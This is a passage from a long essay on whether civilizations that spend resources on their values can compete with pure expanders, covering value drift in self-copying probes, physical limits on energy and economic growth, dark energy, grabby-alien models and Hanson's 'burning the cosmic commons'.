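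An audience member suggested excluding only the locusts and letting everyone else compete. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if the other disadvantages proved minor. He also called his own argument "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick the most awkward rival out of all possible value systems, and real competition may never produce that rival.

In the discussion under *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, one commenter gave an 80 percent chance that defence would take far fewer resources than attack in space, and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose perhaps 20 percent of the future's value. The commenter supported the estimate with a short argument about distance but no calculation. A race to launch probes would put people who wanted to reflect first at a disadvantage, according to another comment. Shulman's option of sending orders after the probes would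 reduce that disadvantage, if the probes could reliably recognise the orders.

Another commenter observed that people use "values" to mean both survival strategies and goals unrelated to survival. A paperclip maximizer can adopt any method that works and still want paperclips, but a traditional culture can't easily do the same, because the customs that keep it going are a large part of what its members value. If they gave up those customs to compete, they might have no way of life left to return to.

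### Whether the intention to spend would last

The copying agent has to preserve its wish to spend through billions of years of behaving as if it had none. Random damage is the easiest threat to deal with. Shulman pointed out that computers, unlike animals, can compare redundant copies of their data and correct the errors. If a stored digit has a one in a million chance of being wrong in any one copy, and errors in different copies are independent, a majority vote is wrong about three times in a trillion with three copies and about once in a hundred thousand trillion with five.

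The more often the probes reproduce, the more reliable the copying must be. If they cross 10 billion light years in leaps of 10 million, each line of descent includes a thousand copyings, and the instruction survives in 99.9 percent of lines even if it fails once in a million copyings. With leaps of only 10 light years there are a billion copyings, and the same survival rate requires a failure rate of one in a trillion.

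Competition wouldn't help to preserve the instruction to spend. It eliminates probes with faulty engines, because they never arrive, but a probe that has lost the instruction still arrives on time and builds more probes like itself. Fish that live in dark caves tend to lose their sight over many generations, partly because blindness is no longer a disadvantage. The instruction is equally useless during expansion, so the designers must make the probes check it.

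In Shulman's race, the burden of this checking could be up to a thousand times that of carrying the instruction before a careless rival gained much of an advantage. A slowdown of one part in a billion would leave the Eudaimonians 10 light years behind at the end, enough to cancel the head start on their own side. To keep that head start over a thousand stops at close to the speed of light, they would have to limit the delay at each stop to less than four days. If checking took a year at every stop, they would finish a thousand years late, and the Locusts would probably reach most of the distant galaxies first.

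Four days is a long time for a computer to compare files, and the probes could also do it in flight. Limits on what a probe may learn or change about itself would probably be a bigger disadvantage than these comparisons. A rival that redesigned itself freely might find a better engine sooner, and error correction doesn't protect against changes the agent makes deliberately.

The hardest case is an agent that comes to value growth because growth is all it ever does. Christiano's organizations seem to do this already, and Carlsmith expects selection to favour it. Valuing growth for itself should give no advantage to an ideal planner, which would expand just as hard for a distant goal, but it would help a mind whose motives shape its skills, as they do in people. Carlsmith suspects that goals and abilities are less separable than his talk assumes, but he adds that anyone who denies the separation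 has to supply a workable alternative. No one has observed an agent keep an unused purpose through even a thousand years of hard competition, so there is little evidence about which kind of mind would do the expanding.

The agent might also reconsider its purpose for good reasons. Christiano compares the situation to that of a sixteenth-century noble who had very specific wishes for the future but no good way to enforce them on us. He worries perhaps ten times less about ordinary drift in values between generations than about other kinds of drift, since our own values came from earlier generations giving way. He also thinks machines may be making most decisions within 60 years, which would make the handover to new values optional. On this view, the plan would fail if the Eudaimonians' successors never spent their resources, but not if they chose to spend them differently.

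The wait might be much shorter than the whole race in most places. Under Hanson's condition, a star system can begin spending once it is too far behind the frontier to affect the leading probes, perhaps while they still have billions of years to travel. But another of Shulman's readers expected the systems left behind to keep doing research and gathering energy, and to beam the results forward. If that help remained valuable, a strict copier would have to keep sending it too, until nothing was left to discover or the frontier had moved out of range.

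## Physical limits on the growth of energy, computation and wealth

Anyone who plans to wait until growth ends before spending is assuming that it will end. The main reason to think it must is that compound growth quickly exhausts any finite supply. Energy is the simplest example. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10^18 joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, an average of about 2.4 percent a year.

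Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated the consequences of such growth in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math. He started from 12 terawatts and assumed annual growth of 2.3 percent, which is roughly a tenfold increase every century. The table repeats his calculation from 19 terawatts and adds a column for 1.7 percent, the growth rate in 2025.

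| Level of energy use | Years at 2.3 percent | Years at 1.7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all of Earth's land (about 7,000 terawatts) | 260 | 350 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth (about 174,000 terawatts) | 400 | 540 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,330 | 1,820 |
| The output of 100 billion suns | 2,430 | 3,320 |

Murphy, who calls his own assumptions deeply flawed, argues that nobody can use this much energy, so the growth rate has to fall. Faster growth would reach the limits sooner. Today's energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's whole output, so a robot economy that doubled its energy use every year would need all of it in about 44 years.

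On Earth, heat becomes a problem long before that. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy calculated that growth at the same rate would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, UC San Diego reported.

If the heat people release grew by 2.3 percent a year, the Earth's average temperature would reach the boiling point of water in roughly 410 years. A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Water boils at 373 kelvin, about 1.3 times the Earth's present average of 288, so an Earth that hot would radiate about 2.8 times as much as it does now. The planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so people would have to release another 220,000 terawatts to heat it that much. After 180 years, their heat would equal 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight,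 enough by the same formula to warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees. Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they can't collect more than arrives.

### Why expansion into space doesn't save exponential growth

Industry in space could avoid heating the Earth, and the Sun puts out 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. Beyond the Sun, distance limits growth. In the last row of the table, people go from one star to 100 billion in 1,100 years. But as Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, light from Earth takes about 60,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy.

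Suppose a civilization expands in every direction at the speed of light, c, and uses everything the moment it arrives. After t years it has claimed a sphere with volume

V = (4/3)πc³t³.

The volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows by a fraction 3/t each year, where t is the number of years since the expansion began. This growth rate is 3 percent after 100 years, 0.3 percent after 1,000 and 0.003 percent after 100,000. It falls below 2.3 percent after about 130 years, and no technology can raise it again if nothing travels faster than light.

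The bound assumes that matter is evenly spread, but stars and galaxies are clumped. A civilization's growth could speed up for a while when it reached a dense region, then slow to almost nothing in the gaps. A civilization could also claim stars first and build the machines to use them later, so that its energy use grew faster than its territory until the machines caught up. Neither effect would sustain compound growth indefinitely, because t³ eventually falls behind any exponential, however low the rate. Over billions of years, the expansion of the universe tightens the limit further.

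### How much computing energy and matter can do

Efficiency could keep improving after the energy supply levels off, though physics limits this too. If minds can run on computers, for example, the same star could support more of them as computers improve.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. Erasure takes a memory cell that could have been in either of two states and leaves it in one known state. The difference between the two states can't disappear, so it passes into the surroundings as disorder, in the form of heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. The Sun's whole output could power about 10^47 erasures a second at that minimum, and each erasure would need less energy in colder surroundings.

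A computer that erases nothing can use less energy than Landauer's limit. An ordinary AND gate erases information because it outputs a 1 only if both input bits are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate outputs enough to work out its inputs. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a machine can do any computation reversibly. It keeps a record of its intermediate steps, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record without erasing it. This takes extra time and memory, and a real machine would still have to erase bits to correct its errors. Reversible computing can therefore reduce the energy used per step to far below Landauer's limit, but not to zero.

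Other limits apply even to reversible machines. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated them for a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most 2E/(πħ) steps a second from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all of the kilogram's mass is available as energy, E is about 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The kilogram's memory can't exceed about 2 × 10^31 bits, the number needed to specify its physical state.

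Such a computer would be hotter than the centre of the Sun, and nobody knows how to build anything like it. It would also have to be almost perfectly reversible. If it erased one bit per operation, it would need the power output of about 4,000 Suns, even if each erasure used only the minimum energy required at room temperature.

Today's hardware is far from these limits, but sustained exponential growth would reach them soon on a cosmic timescale. Suppose a kilogram of hardware now does 10^15 operations a second. If its speed doubled every two years, it would reach Lloyd's limit in about 240 years. From then on, an owner could get more computing only by getting more matter or energy.

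### Whether value can grow without more matter

Economists object to this arithmetic because an economy produces value, which isn't a quantity of matter or energy. During the 75 years in which energy demand grew sixfold, the world economy grew 14-fold, so output per unit of energy more than doubled. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2009), asked why growth of 1 or even 10 percent a year couldn't continue forever in virtual reality, where everyone could preside over a simulated utopia.

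Murphy tried to answer this objection in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue on his blog. He argued that some people will always want real flowers and real rain, so the economy can't reduce its energy needs to nothing. He also argued that energy can't become arbitrarily cheap relative to everything else, because then someone could buy all of it. Noah Smith, an economist who trained in physics, replied at Noahpinion that total growth stays positive even if a hundred people never get any richer. He added that nobody corners the market in air, though it is essential and free, because the price would rise as soon as anyone tried.

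Hanson agrees with Murphy that growth must end but thinks his arguments are wrong. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he uses a standard economic formula,

U = E^a × N^(1−a),

where U is utility (how well off people are), E is energy and N is everything else. If a is 0.1 and N grows by 2 percent a year, U grows by about 1.8 percent a year with no increase in energy at all. Energy takes a steady 10 percent of income throughout. The formula assumes that more of everything else can always make up for a lack of energy. If the two are more like cups and saucers, a fixed supply of energy does put a ceiling on utility.

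Hanson himself argues that N must stop growing too. In *Limits to growth* (2009), he calculated that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years. Our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has about 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times better. Holden Karnofsky gets a similar result with slower growth in *This Can't Go On*. After 8,200 years at 2 percent, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

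Karnofsky then tried to make the number as easy to reach as possible in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy is a person who has a year of such seconds. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those years to be 20 billion times better.

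Sandberg and Manheim imagine an investment that turns the whole mass of the Milky Way into 4 × 10^40 people, leaving none for air or food. Each person produces 10^100 dollars of value a year for 100,000 years. Even if the investment cost no more than humanity could raise today, it would return only about 0.3 percent a year.

Caplan wasn't persuaded, and in a second post at Econlib he imagined a universe that contains one person and a machine that makes whatever that person thinks happen. He asked why, if the person finds virtual reality a good substitute for the real thing, we shouldn't say that his standard of living is infinitely higher than ours. A reader replied that someone who satisfies his most important wishes first gets less from each later one, so even endless wishes may add up to a finite total benefit. The example also doesn't show that growth can continue, because a person who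 already has everything can't have 2 percent more next year.

A better reply to the atom-counting argument is that value may depend on how atoms are arranged. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the galaxy could store at most 10^134 bits, which gives 2^(10^134) possible arrangements. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would take more than 10^135 years to grow by that factor. It could therefore keep making new things after it had run out of new atoms to use.

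But somebody has to value the new things, and by a larger amount each year. Hanson imagines a civilization that has spent a million years improving its virtual realities and still improves them by 4 percent a year. At that rate, they become a billion times better in 529 years. A person should then be willing to swap her current reality for a gamble with a one in two billion chance of the later version and otherwise one half as good as hers. Hanson allows that someone might create creatures with preferences that strong, but he doesn't think humans are like that. Karnofsky likewise says he hasn't proved continued growth impossible. He thinks a civilization that understood what it valued would probably arrange matter in nearly the best way quite soon, rather than improve by 2 percent a year for thousands of years. This seems right for minds like ours.

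Smith expects growth to end for a different reason. He thinks people will eventually be satisfied, probably because they will learn to change their desires, which he considers easier than inventing ever more virtual goods. That would remove ordinary consumers' motive to keep accumulating, but an expander has no reason to make itself easier to satisfy.

The dispute over value matters less for competition than for welfare. Discovering a more beautiful kind of music does not give a rival faster probes. The rival could sell the music for stars, but in Hanson's formula the owners of energy keep receiving the same fraction of income however good everything else becomes. Better designs for living still give an owner a reason to delay using a star if using it next century will be worth twice as much as using it this century.

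### Investing after growth at home has slowed

Shulman's 2018 essay on the returns to interstellar missions, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, suggests that a limit on the size of the economy at home would make investing in such missions more attractive. He estimates that the sunlight that reaches Earth in a year carries about a million times the energy needed to send a probe to another star. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a probe that built collectors all around a similar star could gather each year about 2 × 10^15 times the energy needed to send it.

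A probe that takes 60 years to pay off isn't worth sending while robots at home can double their numbers every year, because 60 years of investment at home would multiply a stake by about 10^18. Once the Solar System is full, investors lose that alternative. Interest rates then depend more on investors' time horizons, and Shulman expects extremely patient investors to outgrow the rest. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about 6 × 10^−14 of its face value. One year of a star's output would still be worth over 100 times the cost of the probe at that rate, but practically nothing at 7 percent.

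This assumes that energy at a distant star is as useful as energy at home. Shulman suggests that the colony could do research or make entertainment and send back the results. It could also ship materials or fuel, although fast transport might deliver only a small fraction of the energy it used. In either case, the investor needs property rights that hold over light years and centuries. If the colonists trade with the Solar System on ordinary terms, the benefits are spread across everyone at home, so no particular investor has a reason to pay for the colony.

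Even perfectly patient investors must discount for the chance of losing what they own. A wealth tax of 2 percent a year forces them to discount at 2 percent or more, and occasional wars and revolutions have a similar effect. Shulman adds, following the economist Martin Weitzman, that the effect weakens over long periods if investors think a stable regime might eventually emerge. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that their property will be safe forever, and otherwise expect to lose 2 percent a year. An investment that pays off in 1,000 years then keeps at least a tenth of its value. Sandberg and Manheim think slow growth supports very low discount rates, but only where people discount because they could earn more elsewhere. Slow growth does little to reduce the risk of loss.

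An economy with no growth can still offer individual owners a good return. On the crowded island of orchards, a patient planter could still earn 5 percent by buying trees from his neighbours, or he could take them by force. He would gain even though the island produced no more than before, or produced less because fighting had damaged the orchards. He could continue until nobody was willing to sell and no remaining trees were worth fighting for.

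The difference between the two rates is greatest at the frontier. After 1,000 years of expansion at the speed of light, the claimed volume can grow by only 0.3 percent a year, while a single probe that reaches an unclaimed star may still yield a thousand trillion times the resources used to send it. The speed of light limits how fast the total grows, but that gives no one a reason to stop launching probes while unclaimed stars remain within reach.

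## When no unclaimed galaxies are left within reach

How long unclaimed stars stay within reach depends on the expansion of the universe. Distant galaxies recede from ours because the space in between is growing, and they are speeding up. Cosmologists call the unknown cause of this acceleration dark energy. In their standard model, its density stays constant, and in the long run the distances between far-apart galaxies double about every 12 billion years.

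A probe in such a universe can travel forever and still pass only a limited number of galaxies. Suppose it moves at the speed of light, and we mark its progress on a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. While the distances between galaxies double for the first time, the probe crosses about 8.7 billion light years of the map. During the second doubling, galaxies start out twice as far apart, so it crosses only 4.3 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on. These distances add up to 17.3 billion light years, so the probe never reaches a galaxy 18 billion light years away on the map.

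Space is growing faster now, in percentage terms, than it will later, which slightly shortens the true limit of our reach. Toby Ord (2021) puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years in *The Edges of Our Universe*. He estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. We can see much further than we can travel, because the light now arriving from the most distant galaxies left when they were far closer. About 95 percent of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach.

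The reachable region shrinks by about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion, so Ord thinks a civilization with no rivals could wait millions of years if waiting noticeably improved its ships or its plans. It would lose 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies by waiting a million years, about 20 percent by waiting a billion years, and about 80 percent by waiting 10 billion years.

By the same figures, the systems behind the frontier can help it for only a limited time. A discovery sent from home 10 billion years from now could reach only a fifth of the galaxies that a message sent today could reach. An agent copying the expanders would therefore gain less and less from research at home, even if there were always more to discover.

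### How speed and stops change the distance

A probe slower than light also loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. If it leaves the Milky Way at half the speed of light and coasts, it passes later galaxies more and more slowly, because they are receding from the Milky Way too. It can recover its speed by stopping at a galaxy, gathering energy there and launching again. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) reports Stuart Armstrong's calculation of how much this helps. The distances are in parsecs, each about 3.26 light years, and the last column gives the reachable volume as a share of the volume that light can reach.

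| Speed and stops | Billion parsecs | Billion light years | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half light speed, one launch | 1.24 | 4.0 | 2 percent |
| Half light speed, a stop every billion years | 2.31 | 7.5 | 12 percent |
| Half light speed, speed constantly restored | 2.36 | 7.7 | 13 percent |
| Light speed | 4.71 | 15.4 | 100 percent |

Sandberg's distance for light is about 7 percent shorter than Ord's. A stop every billion years nearly doubles the distance and multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by more than six. Stopping more often adds very little. At 80 percent of light speed, the stops extend the distance by 60 percent.

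With enough stops, the distance a probe can reach is proportional to its speed, and the number of galaxies within that distance grows with its cube. Probes limited to a tenth of light speed could therefore reach only a thousandth of the galaxies that probes near light speed could. An expander whose probes are 1 percent faster than its rivals' can reach about 3 percent more galaxies.

The frontier is smaller still for anyone who wants something back. Ord notes that a ship or message can make a round trip only within half the limiting radius, about 8.2 billion light years, a region that contains around 2 billion galaxies. A colony further out could never send returns to its investors, and a rival that settled there could never bring its new wealth back to attack them. About seven eighths of the reachable volume therefore matters to people who stay at home only if they care what happens there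 for its own sake.

### Whether dark energy is constant

All these distances assume that dark energy's density stays constant, which means that w, its pressure divided by its energy density, is −1. Ord explains that any fixed w between −1 and −1/3 would still leave a finite number of reachable galaxies. Above −1/3, there would be no limit on how many could be reached. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so the race to claim galaxies would have to end much sooner.

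Since Ord's paper, some evidence has appeared that w changes over time, mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Its second set of data, combined with supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, favoured a changing w at 4.2 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a result that strong about once in 37,000 tries. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 3.3 sigma when astronomers recalibrated the supernovae. In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) added new measurements of distant gas and got 3.2 sigma (about once in 700 tries) with supernovae and 2.7 sigma without them.

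Physicists usually ask for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery, and the result also depends on which data they combine. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) finds less than 3 sigma with two of the three main supernova samples. According to *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w0wa Tension* (2026), the supernovae contribute very little by themselves, and DESI's part of the preference comes entirely from galaxies in one range of distances. A constant w still looks like the safer assumption, though less safe than when Ord made it. The Euclid space telescope's team plans a June 2027 release of the data needed for its own test, according to Aussel (2026) in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*.

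If w is changing, the DESI data suggest that it is now above −1 and used to be lower. Suppose it is −0.8 today and keeps rising along the straight line that cosmologists usually fit, typically by 0.7 each time distances grow by an amount equal to their present size. It would pass −1/3 once distances had grown by two thirds. Acceleration would then stop, and galaxies now out of reach would come back within range. But cosmologists chose the straight line as a simple description of the past, and no established theory predicts that it will continue.

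The treadmill argument would be much stronger if the frontier were limitless, because Shulman's Locusts would then eventually surround the Eudaimonians. But Ord doubts that even such a universe would give any one civilization endless resources. Most matter may decay before distant probes reach it, and if other civilizations arise, however rarely, an expanding one will eventually meet them on every side.

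### Meeting another civilization

Such meetings could also close the frontier in our universe, long before cosmic expansion does. Much of the theory comes from the physicist S. Jay Olson. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), he treated civilizations like bubbles in boiling water, which appear at random and grow until they touch. In a simplified version without cosmic expansion, λ civilizations appear per unit of volume and time, and each expands at speed v. After a time t, the fraction of space that nobody has claimed is

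e^(−(π/3)λv³t⁴).

The fourth power makes space fill up rather suddenly. If a tenth of it is full after 5 billion years, nine tenths is full after about 11 billion. The fourth power also means that the rarity of civilizations has surprisingly little effect on how long this takes. If they appeared 10,000 times less often, filling space would take only 10 times as long.

Since nobody had claimed the Milky Way before we evolved, λ can't be very high, at least for fast expanders. In a 2017 paper, Olson used this fact to estimate how common galaxy-spanning civilizations could be. In nearly all the scenarios he considered plausible, the nearest visible one was at a cosmological distance, far beyond the neighbouring galaxies.

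Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson gave a more specific estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands fast, visibly changes the space it holds and prevents new civilizations from arising there. They assume that evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps to produce beings like us. If there were n such steps, the chance of completing them by time t grows as t^n, so most civilizations should appear late, on planets around small stars that burn for trillions of years. The universe is less than 14 billion years old, so we seem to be strangely early. Their explanation is that grabby civilizations will soon have filled the universe, and nobody like us can appear after that.

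They fitted the model to the number of hard steps suggested by the history of life on Earth, to when we appeared, and to the fact that we see no such civilizations. They estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that our descendants, if they expand, will meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. On this estimate, each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the larger figure is less than 0.2 percent of the 20 billion we could reach in an empty universe.

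Grabby civilizations could hold nearly half the universe without our seeing any, because in the model they expand at close to the speed of light, so the light that would reveal them arrives only shortly before they do. Even a civilization that expands at half the speed of light, in Ord's example, has already come halfway to Earth when it first becomes visible here. The physics is sound, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory predicts an empty sky for most observers at our stage.

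The deadline is also needed only if we are early. Small stars often flare violently and may strip the air from their planets. If those planets rarely support advanced life, much less of it lies in the future, and our date needs less explaining. The model also assumes that our date is typical of civilizations that turn grabby, and nobody knows whether we will. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that our uncertainty about how life begins leaves a substantial probability that we are alone in the observable universe, in which case there is no one to meet. The meeting times therefore seem best read as what follows if a deadline explains our early date.

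If expanders are much rarer than one per 160 billion galaxies, cosmic expansion, rather than a rival, will probably stop a civilization like ours from spreading further. This rough estimate assumes that civilizations set out now and travel at the speed of light. Two such civilizations can meet only if they start within 33 billion light years of each other, twice Ord's limit, and a sphere of that radius contains about 160 billion galaxies.

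A civilization with neighbours would also lose more territory by delaying. If one galaxy in a million produces an expander, the nearest would typically be about 570 million light years away, according to a formula of Sandberg's. Two that set out at the same time at nearly light speed would meet after about 285 million years, and each year that one of them delayed would move the border half a light year closer to it. A civilization with neighbours at that distance on all sides would lose about 0.5 percent of its territory by waiting a million years, compared with 0.02 percent if it were alone.

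### Clusters lose contact, but neighbours don't

By Ord's figures, a probe travelling at the speed of light could reach half of all reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion. Slower probes that return to full speed after each stop would take about as long to reach the same fractions of the fewer galaxies within their range. Soon after that, the settled universe would separate into isolated small groups and larger clusters of galaxies, each held together by gravity while expansion carries it away from the rest. Sandberg puts the final separation at around 100 billion years from now, and Ord at about 150 billion. Our Local Group would be left with its 55 or so galaxies, and the Virgo cluster with around a thousand.

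After the separation, nobody in one cluster can attack, rob, threaten or trade with anybody in another, so the premise that a larger share of the universe brings more power no longer holds between clusters. A spender whose share had fallen to a billionth would have nothing to fear from an expander that held the rest, provided the expander held none of the spender's own cluster.

Ships travelling at 2 percent of light speed could no longer leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years, but signals could still reach other groups for tens of billions of years more. A threat or a persuasive ideology could therefore travel further than an invasion. Ord estimates that nearby groups could exchange messages and replies hundreds of times before they separated.

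Inside a cluster, rivals move closer together. Ord expects the Milky Way and Andromeda to have merged before the separation, and the smaller galaxies of the Local Group to have joined them by about 450 billion years from now. New stars could keep forming for at least a trillion years, and the smallest would burn for trillions more. If Eudaimonians and Locusts had each settled part of the group, they would be within reach of each other all that time. A cluster with a single owner would never face outside rivals again. How the first arrivals divided each cluster would therefore matter more than how many clusters each side held.

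Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, sending out more probes to claim galaxies gains nothing, but owners can still get more from what they have. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent, so a cluster could yield far more energy than its starlight provides. More speculatively, if someone found a way to use dark energy, the supply would keep growing as space expands, but nobody knows whether that is possible. Without such a discovery, total resources stop growing, and by the earlier share formula an owner whose property was safe could spend its whole income without falling behind.

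But an expander's property may not be safe. A claimed galaxy is worth as much to an attacker as an unclaimed one, if the attacker can capture it intact and without using too many resources. While unclaimed galaxies are still within reach, an expander can usually do better by sending its ships to those, because nobody defends them. Once none are left, it can gain more galaxies only by taking them from its neighbours.

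## How much a race for unclaimed resources uses up

Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, what is left to spend or fight over depends on how much the owners used up getting there. Suppose the planters on the crowded island spot an empty one. One boat would be enough to settle it, but if the first to land owns it, each planter may cut down his orchard to build a faster boat or a whole fleet. The race would then use up the orchards without making the new island any larger.

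Hanson called an interstellar race for unclaimed resources "burning the cosmic commons". His argument is mainly about which colonists would win the race, though many readers take the phrase to mean that the race would consume nearly everything.

### Racing from star to star

The colonists in Hanson's 1998 model travel as seeds, packages of machinery and information. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star, and grows into a colony that later sends out seeds of its own. Most of these perish on the way. On an empty frontier, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

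G = (R − F) / (C × A),

where R is the resources the colony has built up by the time it launches, F is the cost of the launching equipment, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must send for one to survive the journey.

Colonists choose how long to build before launching seeds, how far and how fast to send them, and how well to protect them. Building for longer raises R but delays the next generation. Selection favours the combination that advances the frontier fastest while keeping G at 1 or more, so that the colonists don't die out.

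If G were 2, a colony could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still more than replace itself. Its descendants would become the new leading edge. This continues until G falls to 1, when only one of the seeds a colony launches founds another colony, so if a colony launches a thousand seeds, 999 fail to found one.

Tougher seeds are therefore extremely valuable. If the risk per light year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey, a seed that can travel twice as far on average before being destroyed has one chance in a million. Doubling that distance again raises the chance to one in a thousand.

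Colonists at the edge have little left for luxuries because small delays add up over many hops. Suppose each hop covers 10 light years and takes 50 years, 30 for building and 20 for the flight, and a colony's resources are growing by 10 percent a year when it launches. A colony that spends a tenth of its resources on art just before launching needs about 1.1 years to make up the loss. If its descendants do the same at every stop, after 1,000 hops they are about 1,100 years late and more than 200 light years behind, and others have taken the stars in between.

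In two versions of the model, Hanson shows that colonists racing for unclaimed resources do better to wait until growth at home slows before leaving. He infers that colonists with the preferences that selection favours wouldn't leave the Solar System until economic growth there had slowed.

### What the racers leave behind

Eventually most settled space lies far behind the frontier. In 1998, Hanson expected very few colonists to remain there, because those who fell behind would hurry to catch up rather than take on slow projects. The region would look almost empty and still contain vast unused resources. He suggested that our neighbourhood might look as it does because a wave of colonists once passed through.

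By 2008, Hanson thought the race could leave more life behind it. He compared a race without settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. But a lineage can stay competitive at the edge for a long time even if colonies far behind it occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources to settlers, who give up the race and can develop what the racers left. If only a few stars have settlers, they can send seeds to the empty stars nearby. Selection works only weakly against leaving such settlers, so Hanson thinks their behaviour could be somewhat arbitrary.

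A lineage that wants to spend resources on things it values could end up owning most of the settled stars. In the 2008 model, nobody can profitably conquer a developed star system, so a region belongs in the long run to the descendants of whoever left settlers there. If a lineage of music lovers makes up 1 percent of the colonists at the edge and leaves settlers at every stop, while the other 99 percent leave them at one stop in a thousand, the music lovers will own about 91 percent of the settled stars. They would have to leave settlers this often without losing their place at the edge, and Hanson adds that selection among the settlers might eventually favour some of their habits over others.

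Neither of Hanson's works estimates what fraction of all resources the racers burn. A participant in the 2026 exchange between Dai and Greenblatt, apparently Toby Ord, noted this and said the title had kept him from noticing it earlier. He thought the papers were compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of all resources. For example, if colonists took 500,000 years to cross the galaxy and used all the light from a star like the Sun throughout that time, they would use about one part in 30 million of the energy in the star's mass, though nobody knows how much of the rest a civilization could extract.

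### The assumptions behind the race

Hanson gave his 5 percent estimate for a set of assumptions taken together. Under these assumptions, seeds can't reliably cross a million light years in one voyage, so each line of colonists passes through many generations. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, and everyone has nearly the same technology. Each star has a limited stock of resources that colonists can use quickly, and owning several neighbouring stars brings few savings. Colonists also differ in temperament and pass it on to their successors.

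An agreement could prevent the race, but Hanson thinks people would have to enforce it early. While the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, a later and richer expedition could overtake colonists who broke the rules. Once growth there slows, colonists with a long lead are hard to catch or threaten, since a distant target has more time to dodge a weapon. After enough varied colonists have escaped, nobody can enforce the agreement at the frontier.

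The time lost depends heavily on the number of stops. The art lovers in the earlier example lost 1.1 years at each of 1,000 stops, but would have lost only 1.1 years in total if they had crossed the same 10,000 light years in a single flight. In earlier work, Armstrong and Sandberg described how a civilization could use a small fraction of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy, where the probes could send others to the surrounding stars. This takes only a few generations, so selection has little time to work.

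### How much speed costs

Armstrong and Sandberg did not design their plan for speed, so rivals might still waste resources trying to go faster. Sandberg worked out the cost in 2018. Suppose a civilization makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them, with perfect efficiency. The probes then travel at

v = c√(1 − f²).

A civilization can send its probes faster if it makes fewer of them. If it makes half its mass into probes, they travel at 87 percent of the speed of light. If it makes only a tenth into probes, they reach 99.5 percent, and with a hundredth they reach 99.995 percent.

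The probes also have to stop. Even if a perfect rocket turned all its fuel into light, the civilization would have to launch that fuel along with the payload. Sandberg's formulas for launching and braking together imply that delivering 1 kilogram of payload at speed v uses 1/(1 − v/c) kilograms of mass in total, including the payload. The table applies this formula to a journey of a million light years.

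| Speed, as a percentage of light speed | Mass used per kilogram of payload | Arrival after a beam of light |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 kilograms | 111,000 years |
| 99 | 100 kilograms | 10,100 years |
| 99.9 | 1 tonne | 1,000 years |
| 99.99 | 10 tonnes | 100 years |

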